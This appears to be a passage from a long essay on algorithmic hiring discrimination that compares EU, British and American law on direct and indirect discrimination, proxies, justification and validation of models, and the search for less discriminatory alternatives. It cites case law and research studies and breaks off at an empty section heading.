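Most writing on algorithmic bias has concentrated on indirect discrimination, largely because of the influence of American law. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), the legal scholars Jeremias Adams-Prassl and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth and the computer scientist Reuben Binns argue that this focus is undesirable and legally mistaken. Direct discrimination in European law does not require intention, so a model can discriminate directly even if no programmer was prejudiced.

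Direct discrimination can be inherent, meaning that the criterion itself is inseparable from the protected characteristic. Amazon's CV tool reportedly marked down graduates of two women's colleges. A rule written by an employer to reject those graduates would be hard to call neutral, and the result for them is the same if a model learns the rule from past hiring.

In subjective discrimination, the characteristic influences the decision-maker, consciously or not. British law has long recognised that a recruiter who unconsciously marks down Black candidates discriminates directly. Suppose a company trains a model on that recruiter's decisions and the model copies them. It would be strange if automating the process gave the company a chance to justify rejections that were direct discrimination when the recruiter made them. This argument is powerful, particularly when the developers set out to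 imitate human decisions, but it is hard to apply. A model has no state of mind for a judge to assess, and its training data may come from hundreds of recruiters with different prejudices.

Parviainen (2024), in *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*, also thinks that European direct discrimination law could cover proxies in hiring software if someone can detect and understand them. If nobody can, Parviainen suggests that a claimant might still show that the protected characteristic determined the decision. That would follow *CHEZ*, but such evidence is hard to find when the model learned the proxy without anyone noticing.

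### The two-part test

Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth later developed the idea of inherent discrimination with the computer scientist Hilde Weerts. Their framework requires a claimant to show both proxy capacity and proxy use. Proxy capacity means that a feature, or a combination of features, is inextricably linked to the characteristic. Proxy use means that the feature or combination had a significant influence on how the model treated her, though it need not have been the only or main influence.

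Their census example shows why capacity requires more than counting. The entry "Husband" matches men almost perfectly because of what the word means. Birth in Laos matches the category "Asian or Pacific Islander" perfectly, but the data include only 23 people born there, and under *Jyske Finans* a country of birth does not establish ethnic origin. Weerts and colleagues therefore think a court would probably accept "Husband" as inseparable from sex but would be less likely to accept Laos as inseparable from race.

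The requirement of use excludes characteristics that are merely in the background. Weerts and colleagues imagine a woman who works at a women-only gym and steals from a bag in the changing room. She had access to the room because she is a woman, but her employer dismisses her for theft. Similarly, a model might receive data that reveals an applicant's sex and reject her for lacking a licence the job requires.

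The framework is more useful for identifying strong claims than for clearing models. Weerts and colleagues say that a model can fail to meet their test and still discriminate directly, for instance through subjective discrimination. A vendor therefore could not use the framework to certify compliance.

### Why learned proxies rarely qualify

One objection is that almost no proxy a model learns matches a protected group exactly. Even the word "women's", which Amazon's tool penalised, can appear on the CV of a man who coached a women's football team. Under the British test, one such man might be enough to defeat a claim of direct discrimination, although European judges would probably be more flexible. A writing style common among women is a much less exact match, and there may be no clear boundary between people who have it and people who do not.

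It also matters whether the model rewards or penalises the proxy. Parviainen mentions an audit of a CV-screening algorithm that favoured the name Jared and people who had played lacrosse at high school. Nearly everyone who benefits from the preference for Jared is male, but the disadvantaged group is far from exclusively female because it includes men with other names. A model that penalises a feature found only among women is therefore easier to challenge as direct discrimination than one that rewards a feature found only among men.

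Courts could relax the test and accept, for example, a 90% match. But they would need a reason for choosing 90%, and much of what now counts as indirect discrimination could become direct. Duke Power's diploma rule and the minimum height rules for prison guards also excluded some groups more than others. If a high enough percentage made the discrimination direct, an employer with an excellent reason for such a rule could no longer justify it.

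Combining features makes the problem worse. With enough data, an analyst could probably find a combination of school, employer, dates and hobbies that applies to one rejected woman and to no man in the pool. That combination would correspond exactly to sex only because the analyst had searched for it. Weerts and colleagues would require a causal explanation as well as a match, which is a sensible safeguard. A court should be willing to accept the combination of age and attendance at a former boys' school as a proxy for sex, because the school once refused girls. It should be much more sceptical of a combination whose link to sex nobody can explain.

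These objections are good reasons to keep the category of inherent discrimination narrow, but they do not answer the argument about copied prejudice. If an employer knowingly trains a model to imitate recruiters who rejected women for being women, the fact that the model recognises women by inexact verbal cues seems a poor reason to let the employer justify the result.

### Prince and Schwarcz on predictive power

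Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz distinguish proxy discrimination by why the proxy works rather than by how closely it matches the protected characteristic. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), they define it as a subset of disparate impact in which a neutral feature is useful for prediction at least partly because it is linked to that characteristic.

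Weerts and colleagues illustrate their definition with an insurer that charges members of a Huntington's disease support group more. Membership predicts medical costs because members are more likely to carry the gene that causes the disease. Part-time work could help a car insurer predict claims if women drive more safely on average and work part-time more often. In both cases, the feature's predictive value comes from its link to the protected trait.

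A hiring model that rewards a wide vocabulary might disadvantage religious applicants for a different reason. Suppose education improves people's vocabulary and also makes them less likely to be religious. Vocabulary would then predict qualifications through education, and its association with religion would be incidental. Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, this is ordinary disparate impact rather than proxy discrimination, even if the model excludes just as many religious people.

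The definition depends on assumptions about causes that the parties will dispute, and several causes may operate together. It is also a scholarly definition, not a legal one, so a feature can meet it and still be a loose proxy that European courts would assess as indirect discrimination.

### Why American law differs

In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the United States Supreme Court held that a rule favoring a group made up almost entirely of men did not violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Massachusetts gave military veterans absolute preference for many civil service jobs, and more than 98% of its veterans were men. Helen Feeney, a state employee, repeatedly scored well in examinations, but the state ranked her below male veterans with lower scores. The state knew that the rule would harm women, but Feeney had to show that it had adopted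 the rule at least partly "because of" that harm, not merely "in spite of" it.

The claimant in *Feeney* might also have lost a direct discrimination claim in Britain, although the case is sometimes taken to show how much stricter American law is. Many men were not veterans, so the group at a disadvantage did not consist only of women. The two systems differ more clearly on pregnancy. In *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a company could leave pregnancy out of its disability plan without discriminating by sex, because the people who were not pregnant included women. Congress overturned the result in 1978 by amending Title VII to cover pregnancy. The Court of Justice reached the opposite conclusion in *Dekker* without any such amendment.

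*Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts use a similar idea of intention for disparate treatment under Title VII and the age discrimination law. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court held that dismissing a worker to stop his pension rights from vesting was not in itself age discrimination, even though older workers tend to have served for longer. It left open whether an employer would be liable for targeting people with a certain pension status because it assumes they are older. A person who deliberately uses a proxy can therefore be liable for disparate treatment. A model that learns the same proxy from its training data has no such purpose, so the claimant must show that the people who built or kept it did. Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination against Workday failed on this issue.

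### Applying the tests to career gaps

In the invented example, the pattern of career gaps and part-time work appears in the CVs of 200 women and 50 men, so 80% of the people with it are women. When the auditor neutralised the pattern, 60 more women and 15 more men passed.

A British court would almost certainly reject a direct discrimination claim based on the pattern alone. The 800 women without the pattern would not defeat the claim, because a criterion can discriminate directly against part of a group. But 15 men failed for the same reason as the 60 women, so the correspondence between the pattern and sex is not exact, and the applicant should claim indirect discrimination under section 19 instead.

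Under the framework of Weerts and colleagues, she can prove use but not capacity. The auditor's test shows the pattern changed the outcome for 60 women, but the link between the pattern and sex is probabilistic. Some women could say they would not have taken a career break but for being women, yet courts have traditionally treated rules that penalise part-time work or career breaks as indirect discrimination, as Lady Hale did in *Naeem*.

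In the EU the applicant might also have an argument based on *CHEZ*. The 50 men would not defeat it, just as the presence of other residents did not prevent a finding of discrimination against Roma people. She would need evidence that sex was the employer's reason for adopting or keeping the model. An email showing that a manager wanted fewer applicants with young children might help, especially if it showed that the manager was concerned only about mothers. If the employer merely learned about the gap and kept the model because it found good staff, the claim would still be indirect.

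Under Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth's argument about subjective discrimination, a woman penalised for a career gap could point to the recruiters whose callbacks trained the model. If they had rejected women because of their sex, she could argue that the model continued their direct discrimination. The employer might reply that the model penalised men and women with career gaps equally, but that would be a weak answer. The model had no data on applicants' sex, so it would have penalised men with gaps even if gaps were useful only as a sign that an applicant was female.

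Prince and Schwarcz's definition depends on the same history. If recruiters disliked career gaps regardless of sex, the pattern predicted callbacks directly, and this is ordinary disparate impact. If they disliked women, the pattern was useful because it helped to identify women, which meets the definition. An analyst could look for evidence by adding applicants' sex to the training data and retraining the model. If the pattern then lost most of its weight, much of its predictive power probably came from sex. Whatever the result, an American applicant would have only a disparate impact claim unless she could prove that the employer chose or kept the model because it harmed women.

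Her direct claim in Europe would be much stronger if the model had learned to penalise the words "maternity leave" instead of career gaps in general. *Dekker* would then be close to her case, and Britain's Equality Act separately forbids treating a woman unfavourably because she has taken maternity leave. An auditor who finds a broad pattern should therefore check whether a narrower pattern within it accounts for it.

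## Testing the aim and the suitability of the model

If the rejected applicant has only an indirect discrimination claim, the employer can still win by justifying the model. The employer must show that it had an aim the law accepts and that the model is a suitable way to achieve it. If the model is suitable, the employer may also have to show that no less harmful model would have achieved the aim equally well.

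### The European test

The test comes from *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz* (1986), a ruling of the European Court of Justice. Karin Weber von Hartz had worked for the German department store Bilka for 15 years, some of them part-time. Bilka refused her an occupational pension because she had not worked full-time for long enough, a condition that excluded far more women than men. The company said it wanted as few part-timers as possible, since they tended to refuse to work late afternoons and Saturdays. The Court held that the exclusion could be justified if it met "a real need on the part of the undertaking" and was an appropriate and necessary way to meet that need. It left the German courts to decide whether Bilka had shown this.

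The UK Supreme Court explained in *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012) how to apply the test. Homer, a retired detective inspector, gave legal advice to police forces for the Police National Legal Database. He had no law degree, and did not need one when he joined in 1995. In 2005 the organisation introduced a grading structure that reserved the top grade for people with a law degree. It refused him that grade when he was 62, although he met every other criterion. He was due to retire at 65, and a part-time degree would have taken him at least four years.

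Nobody disputed that recruiting and retaining good staff was a legitimate aim, but Lady Hale pointed out that it was several aims. A degree requirement might help to attract new lawyers without helping to keep experienced advisers such as Homer. The employment tribunal had also treated "appropriate" and "necessary" as interchangeable, whereas a measure must be both. For example, a pay scale based on age is not an appropriate way to reward experience. The tribunal must itself weigh the employer's needs against the discriminatory effect, so it is not enough that a reasonable employer might think the measure justified. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the tribunal, which found the requirement unjustified, according to XpertHR's *Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police v Homer*.

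An employer that says its model "finds the best candidates" has stated its aim too vaguely. "Best" might mean people who do the work well, stay for years or need little training. A model that predicts who will stay may be useless for predicting who will do the work well.

### Aims, savings and generalisations

The law has no closed list of legitimate aims. Tobler finds that the Court of Justice accepts most aims fairly easily, as it did with fraud prevention in *CHEZ*, but is much stricter about the means. There must be a genuine need for the aim, and the defendant must pursue it consistently and systematically. The employer in the invented example should have little trouble showing a legitimate aim, because it cannot interview all 2,000 applicants and needs some way to choose. It might have trouble showing consistency if it lets managers' friends skip the screening.

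Saving money is not a sufficient aim by itself. In *Kutz-Bauer* (2003), a German scheme for older part-time workers excluded people who already qualified for a full state pension, which women could do at 60 and men only at 65. The Court of Justice held that budgetary considerations could not justify this, because women's right to equal treatment would then depend on the state of public finances. British courts follow the same principle but apply it less strictly than its wording suggests. In *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020), the Court of Appeal accepted that an employer under a government pay freeze could pursue the aim of living within its means. An employer therefore cannot justify a model merely by saying that the model costs less than recruiters, but it can argue that it has a limited number of recruiters and must use their time well.

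The Court of Justice has also rejected justifications that rest on generalisations. In *Rinner-Kühn* (1989), the German government defended a law that denied sick pay to people working ten hours a week or less by arguing that these workers were less integrated into the business. In *Nimz* (1991), the city of Hamburg promoted part-timers more slowly because it thought full-timers acquired skills faster. The Court called these arguments generalisations about categories of workers. Hamburg would have had to show how experience related to the particular work. In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court said that "mere generalisations" about whether a rule encouraged recruitment could not show that the rule was suitable.

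A learned model consists entirely of generalisations, such as that people with career gaps tend to do worse. Its developers have measured these generalisations, whereas Hamburg only assumed its own. An employer has the kind of evidence that Hamburg lacked if it has checked the model against the performance of its own staff in the same job. If it relies on a vendor's assurance that the model "predicts performance", it is in much the same position as Hamburg was.

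### Validation in the United States

Title VII requires a practice to be job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity. Congress defined neither term, and the Justice Department now favours a weaker reading of business necessity. The US Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) is still the leading case on the evidence an employer needs.

Albemarle ran a paper mill in North Carolina and reserved its skilled jobs for white workers until 1964. It then let Black workers transfer to those jobs if they passed two tests, the Beta and the Wonderlic, but few did. Four months before the trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist to validate the tests, or check whether they measured something that mattered for the job. He spent half a day at the mill and designed a study for its officials to carry out. They compared the test scores of 105 employees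 with rankings by two supervisors, who did not know the scores. The trial court found the results convincing.

The Supreme Court did not. Relying on federal guidelines, it required proof by professional methods that a test was "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of work behavior". It found four main defects in Albemarle's study, and each could easily recur with a hiring model:

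| Defect in Albemarle's study | How it could recur with a model |
|---|---|
| The Beta test correlated with the rankings in only three of ten job groups, and nobody had analysed which skills the jobs required | A vendor validates its model for one job and sells it for another |
| Supervisors ranked staff by who "did a better job", without saying what that meant | The label "good performer" means different things to different managers |
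| Most of the staff studied were near the top of their career ladders | Developers learn from senior staff and use the model to select beginners |
| The staff were experienced and almost all white, while many applicants were neither | Developers test the model only on people whom the firm has already hired |

The Court was also wary of the study because the mill's own officials had run it just before the trial. Another reason to doubt the tests was that some white employees in high-ranking jobs could not pass them. An applicant's expert could check whether the model would likewise reject successful employees by running it on the CVs they submitted when they applied.

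The *Albemarle* standard's requirement of statistical significance has become much easier to meet because employers can now use much larger samples. In a group of 105 people, a correlation has to be about 0.19 or higher to be significant. With 100,000 people, a correlation of 0.01 is significant, although it explains only a ten-thousandth of the variation in performance. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, in the *South Carolina Law Review*, therefore proposes that courts ask whether a correlation is reasonable evidence instead of whether it is significant. It also recommends validating a model against the essential functions of the position, which the employer would first have to identify through a proper job analysis. Few employers could validate a model this way by pointing to a general-purpose score.

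### The argument that accuracy is enough

Duke Power adopted its tests without studying whether they worked. Developers of a learned model can hardly make the same mistake, because training consists of finding features that predict an outcome. Barocas and Selbst (2016) argue in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that this makes disparate impact law a weak protection against such models. American case law and the federal guidelines allow an employer to justify a practice by showing that it predicts future performance. An employer can therefore defend a model by showing that it is accurate, even if the correlations it uses exist only because of past discrimination. Unless the claimant can show that those correlations are spurious, the employer will probably win.

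Some European scholars expect a similar result. *Discriminatory algorithms. A proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim?* (Martínez-Ramil, 2022) reviews the Court of Justice's case law and agrees with earlier writers that most discriminatory AI outputs would satisfy the EU's justification test. Mezei and Träger, in *The Digital Equality Turn in the EU*, report that courts have often accepted efficiency or predictive accuracy as a legitimate aim. The European cases they cite give this claim only limited support, because none involved a predictive model, and in *Bilka* and *CHEZ* the Court left the national courts to decide whether the defendant had justified the practice.

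Mezei and Träger also describe a more relevant Dutch case. The life insurer Dazure set its premiums mainly by postcode, which tended to make insurance more expensive in poorer districts where many people from ethnic minorities lived. The Dutch equality body accepted that this put people from ethnic minorities at a disadvantage but found it justified, because postcode was a statistically validated predictor of life expectancy and asking customers about their income instead would have intruded more on their privacy.

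The Dazure decision shows that a proxy can pass the test because it predicts well. But life insurers predict death, an unusually clear outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Employers seldom have such a reliable measure of success.

*Fair Enough?* (2023) argues that if an employer may use every variable that correlates with the outcome, whatever its link to a protected characteristic, the ban on indirect discrimination would prohibit very little. But this is an argument about what the law should be, and doesn't prove that a court would reject accuracy as a defence. As *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* notes, the ban is not a clear-cut rule, so any forecast of how courts will treat accurate models is uncertain.

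### An accurate model with the wrong target

The best-known evidence against relying on accuracy is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The study used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted patients' costs about equally well for both groups.

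The hospital wanted to find the patients who most needed help, and cost was a poor measure of need. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. As a result, they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

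The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, demanding that the company stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm had no racially disparate effect. No court decided whether the original algorithm was justified.

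If one had, the answer might have depended on how the defendant stated its aim. A hospital that said it wanted to find the sickest patients would have struggled to show that the algorithm was suitable, while an insurer that said it wanted to forecast its spending would have found this much easier. Similarly, the invented employer trained its model on recruiters' callbacks, but it needs people who can do the job. It should not be able to justify the model by saying that it wanted to predict callbacks.

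Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, accordingly treat the choice of target as part of whether the aim is legitimate under British law. They also distinguish real differences between people from errors in the model's estimates. A model might correctly detect that more men than women in the pool hold a certificate, but it might also underestimate women because its training data included few of them. They propose a standard called conditional estimation parity, under which people with the same legitimate qualifications should not face larger or more unfavourable errors because of their sex or race. This would stop an employer from presenting a model's mistakes as differences in ability. However, nobody can observe an applicant's true probability of success, so the errors have to be estimated too.

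American courts have sometimes been lenient about the target. In the Supreme Court's *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington police challenged a verbal ability test that they failed about four times as often as white applicants. The majority accepted the test because scores were related to recruits' results in training courses. The dissenters objected that the police had not shown that training results were related to job performance. An employer could cite the majority to defend a target that only approximates good work. But callbacks are further from the job than training is, since they record only what a recruiter thought of a CV.

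Even a model with the right target may be less accurate after deployment than in testing if new applicants differ from those in the data. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* suggests that a court might have accepted the accuracy of Amazon's hiring tool on a test set as a justification. A rejected applicant will find it hard to show that accuracy has fallen since testing without knowing how the employer collected the data and tested the model.

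### Whether the employer must explain the patterns

A model may predict the right target well without anyone knowing why it works. Grimmelmann and Westreich (2017) consider this problem in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, a mock judgment set in a fictional American state populated by talking animals. To predict how well recruits will perform, the police department there trains a model on its personnel files, which record thousands of details, including officers' favourite songs, but it removes their species. Everyone agrees that the measure of performance is fair, and the model predicts it, but the department starts to hire almost only carnivores.

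The judgment illustrates the problem with four officers:

| Officer | Group | Actual performance | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 |

The scores correlate with performance at about 0.45, which would please most employers. But every carnivore gets 150 and every herbivore gets 100, so the scores only show which group each officer belongs to. Charles gets the same score as Amy, and Denise gets the same score as Bert. If the department had simply hired carnivores because they performed better on average, it would plainly have broken the law.

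The fictional court rules that the department must show that the model predicts performance and explain why it does. The department could, for instance, identify the factors with the most weight and show why they matter, as running speed matters for catching criminals. If nobody can explain the model, the department loses, because it was in the best position to understand and control the model. This ruling would largely defeat Barocas and Selbst's argument, since a model's accuracy would no longer be enough to justify its use.

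No real court appears to have gone this far, and under *Albemarle*, a statistical correlation is enough if the study is sound. The requirement could also rule out models that select good staff fairly, just because they are complicated. And explanations are easy to invent. An employer might say that people with career gaps have out-of-date skills, which sounds plausible but may be false for this job.

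The table suggests a more modest requirement that courts could impose under existing law. The employer would have to show that the score predicts performance among women alone and among men alone. The police department's model would fail, because it gives every member of a group the same score. Nobody would need to understand the model to apply this test. Passing would show that the score contains more than the applicant's sex, but a model could still pass if it measured real ability and also deducted points for being a woman.

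Once a claimant has shown that a particular pattern causes much of the disadvantage, the employer should have to explain it. In the invented example, career gaps combined with part-time work account for 30% of the difference between women and men. In *Danfoss*, the Court of Justice expected an employer to show that adaptability mattered for employees' specific tasks, and there is no obvious reason to expect less when a model chose the criterion. The employer could compare the work of staff who returned from a career break with that of colleagues who never took one.

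The burden of proof may decide the case. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* points out that justification in EU law depends partly on where the bias came from, which victims often cannot discover. But in the EU, in Britain and under Title VII, the employer must prove justification, so the employer should lose if neither side can show whether the model learned from ability or from prejudice.

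### What a 70% success rate proves

Suppose the invented employer can show that 525 of the 750 people the model passed, or 70%, would succeed in the job. This is better evidence than a high score on predicting callbacks, because it concerns performance in the job.

The success of 525 of the 750 selected applicants doesn't show that the model is good at finding capable people, because that depends on how many of the 1,250 rejected applicants would also have succeeded. If 70% of them would have, 1,400 of the 2,000 applicants were capable. Choosing 750 at random would then also have produced about 525 successes, and the model would have excluded women for no benefit.

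The Philadelphia transit police required recruits to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which far fewer women than men could do. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (2002), they presented evidence that 70% to 90% of the people who passed the run could meet the physical standards of the job, compared with 5% to 20% of those who failed. The federal appeals court accepted the requirement as a business necessity. An employer that could show a similar difference in job ability between the people its model passes and those it rejects would have a strong case on suitability.

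Most employers lack this evidence because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. The employer could obtain it by scoring everyone in one hiring round without showing recruiters the scores, then comparing the scores with the new employees' work. It should report the results separately for women and men. If women just above the cut-off do much better than men just above it, the model is probably giving women lower scores than men who would do the job equally well.

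The 70% figure would be much weaker evidence if "success" meant a good rating from past managers. For example, managers might rate 80 out of 100 men as successes but only 60 out of 100 women, even though all of them do the job equally well. An employer picking from this group at random would then have a 70% success rate, compared with 80% if it picked only men. A model that learned to reject women would therefore appear more accurate, although it had not found better workers. Testing it on more data from the same managers would not reveal the error, because the new ratings would contain the same bias.

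*Albemarle* allows employers to use supervisors' ratings but requires them to collect the ratings with care. The invented employer should have given its managers specific criteria based on the tasks in the job, and kept the model's scores from them so that the scores could not influence the ratings. It could also check the ratings against something less subjective, such as error rates or samples of work that assessors mark without knowing who produced them. If women do as well as men on those measures but get lower ratings, the employer cannot rely on the 525 as evidence of who would do the job well.

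## Testing necessity against less discriminatory models

The invented employer can show that its model is a suitable way to find staff and still lose if another model would find staff just as well while passing more women. Someone challenging Duke Power's diploma rule would have had to think of a substitute, but the developers of a learned model can train hundreds on data they already have, and some will perform about as well as the one the employer chose.

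### Why equally good models treat groups differently

Computer scientists call it model multiplicity when many models perform about equally well on a task but decide individual cases differently. This happens because models make mistakes, and two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose five women and five men apply for a job that three of each could do. One model passes the three capable men and one capable woman. Another passes two capable men and two capable women. Both models are right about eight of the ten applicants and pass only capable people, but the impact ratio is 0.33 for the first model and 1 for the second.

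Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor the second model. The developers may get either one, depending on chance or the type of model they use. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) gives the example of a linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The two can be equally accurate but reach their predictions in quite different ways.

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with less impact almost always exists. They think it makes little sense to call the first model necessary if reasonable effort would have found the second. They accept that there are limits, since a very accurate model makes few mistakes to redistribute.

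Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculated where that limit lies. In the simplest version, a model's score is the share of capable people it passes minus the share of incapable people it passes. Suppose 600 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women could do a job. A perfect model would pass those 1,100 people and score 1, but its selection rates for men and women would differ by ten percentage points. Rejecting 100 of the capable men would close the gap with the smallest loss, lowering the score to 0.91. So only a model that scores above 0.91 has to lose accuracy to equalise the rates. A model that passes 70% of capable people and 30% of incapable people scores 0.4, well below that threshold. But the calculation assumes that someone already knows who is capable, so it does not guarantee that developers could find a better model in practice.

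### The argument for a duty to search

Under Title VII, the claimant has to identify a less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues argue that this makes little sense for models. Developers routinely compare many candidate models to find the most accurate one, and could compare selection rates at the same time. A rejected applicant usually has neither the data nor the money to make these comparisons. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) notes that the homeowners who sued State Farm asked in their complaint whether equally valid ways of processing claims would reduce the racial effect. They had no means of finding out. According to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), straightforward ways of finding an alternative require the trained model or much of its training data.

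Black and colleagues want courts to treat a reasonable search for less discriminatory models as part of proving business necessity. Before deployment, an employer would have to collect or estimate applicants' protected characteristics, measure the disparity, look for better models and record why it stopped looking. How much it should spend on the search would depend on the size of the disparity and on what other firms in the industry do. It could not object that it had already paid for the original model, and it would have to explain why it rejected any better model it found. Claimants could still propose alternatives that the employer had missed.

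The proposal has some support in older cases. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), a federal appeals court required employers to show that no acceptable alternative would serve the business equally well with less racial impact. *Albemarle* then described showing an alternative as the claimant's task, although the 1978 federal guidelines required employers to look for alternatives when validating a test. In 1991 Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*, but did not say what that law was. In *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006), an appeals court still said the employer's burden included showing that no other effective measures existed.

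This argument is respectable, but the statute lets a claimant win by demonstrating an alternative, which is hard to reconcile with requiring the employer to prove that none exists. Black and colleagues propose a lighter duty, which an employer could meet by searching properly and finding nothing. In the longer version of their argument, *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), they acknowledge that no court had yet addressed the question.

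### How a search runs

The developers first divide their past cases into three parts. They train candidate models on one part, compare them on another, and keep the third for a final check.

They can vary the candidates by removing groups of features, changing the random seed that starts the training, or retraining on a random sample of the data. They can also change what the model predicts. Black and colleagues cite tax-audit models that had less disparate impact when they predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was fraud. This needed no new data. Another method adds the gap to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

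loss = prediction error + λ × |men's selection rate − women's selection rate|

With λ at zero, the developers get an ordinary model. Raising λ makes training accept more prediction error in return for a smaller gap.

The developers then plot each candidate's accuracy against its impact ratio. They can discard any candidate that another beats on both. The rest form the Pareto frontier, where improving the impact ratio means losing some accuracy. If the employer's current model lies below the frontier, the employer could switch to one that does better on one measure and no worse on the other. Before choosing a replacement, the developers should check that it does not create a new disadvantage for another group, such as older applicants.

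Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, replaced trial and error with an exact search of linear models. Their program minimises the gap between two groups in the share of good borrowers refused. The new model must not refuse more good borrowers overall, or approve more bad ones, than the lender's model does. This protects the lender better than a rule about overall accuracy, which would allow a costly mistake to replace a cheaper one. The program also calculates the smallest gap that any linear model could achieve on the data, so it can sometimes prove that no better linear model exists.

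The researchers ran 18 audits, using three public data sets, two types of starting model and three sets of lending conditions. They found a less discriminatory model every time, and the improvement held on fresh data in 15 audits. In one audit, the gap between people with short credit records and everyone else fell from 13.9 percentage points to 3.3, while both kinds of mistake became slightly rarer. A short credit record is not a protected characteristic, although it often correlates with one. When the starting model was a random forest, the researchers had to let the linear alternative make slightly more mistakes.

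Laufer and colleagues tested a much simpler search. They trained 10,000 versions of each model by changing the random seed or resampling the data. They then repeatedly drew up to 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest gap between groups on one set of data, and measured it on another. On the 1994 census data, where the task is to predict who earns over $50,000, the search reduced the gap for every type of model:

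| Model and search | Change in gap (percentage points) | Change in usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampling | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression, resampling | −1.7 | −0.019 |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 | +0.013 |
| Random forest, resampling | −1.0 | +0.012 |

The search did not significantly reduce the gap on German credit data, which covered only 1,000 people and had a tiny gap to begin with. With the random forest on the census data, the search picked the version that turned out best on fresh data only 30% to 37% of the time. A company that searches honestly will therefore often reject a model that later proves fairer. Laufer and colleagues warn against treating such a rejection as proof of wrongdoing.

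Both teams used the census and German data, neither of which concerns hiring. Their results are good evidence that searching for a less discriminatory model can help, but they do not show how much a hiring model would improve.

Companies also need to know when they can stop searching for a less discriminatory model, since the next one might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the value of continuing, so that a company can show it has searched enough. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model can be computationally intractable, but that a company with full information could efficiently come close to it. If courts required a claimant's alternative to be noticeably better than the company's model, the company could protect itself without finding the least discriminatory one.

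*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a formal test of whether a less discriminatory model exists. The test starts from the hypothesis that none does and checks whether the data contradict it. This favours the defendant when data are scarce, because a small sample will rarely provide enough evidence to reject the hypothesis. A European employer has to prove necessity, so it should not be able to rely solely on a failure to reject it.

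### Gains that vanish on new data

A search can produce a model that looks fairer only because it fits the data used to choose it. In one of the German credit audits by Gillis and colleagues, the starting model refused 36.2% of good borrowers and the alternative refused none. But the program had fitted the alternative to only 200 people, with 56 features available, so the model had probably memorised some of them.

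Laufer and colleagues show that numbers alone cannot solve this problem. If no two applicants are identical, someone can always write a rule that is perfectly accurate on one data set and has no disparity on another, by listing whom to pass. A claimant could therefore always produce an alternative that beats the employer's model on existing records. They propose that a court ask whether the alternative can "reasonably" be expected to perform as well on future applicants, and be more sceptical if it is much more complicated than the original.

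The claimant also has the advantage of hindsight. Two models may look identical in testing but produce different gaps between groups once real applicants arrive, and the employer had to choose between them before it could see those gaps. Laufer and colleagues would judge the employer's past conduct on the data it had before deployment. The later data are more useful for deciding which model it should use from now on, even if they don't show whether it was at fault.

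Companies can also report results selectively. If a vendor measured the invented model on 100 separate samples of 2,000 CVs, the gap would average 15 points, but the smallest result would typically be just under 10. Reporting only that result would make the model look much fairer than it is. Researchers call this "D-hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, in which scientists try analyses until one gives a significant result. A court should ask how many models and samples the company tried, and rely on a test set that nobody used to choose between the models.

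The same thing can happen with the choice of fairness measure. Gillis and colleagues minimised the gap in the share of good borrowers refused, but a smaller gap does not necessarily mean a better impact ratio. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) argue in *Modernizing Fair Lending* that regulators have focused too narrowly on equal outcomes and should also look at how accurately a model predicts for each group. That criticism is reasonable, but it gives companies another measure to choose from. An employer should name its measure in advance, and in an indirect discrimination case it should always report selection rates.

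### Upstart and the price of accuracy

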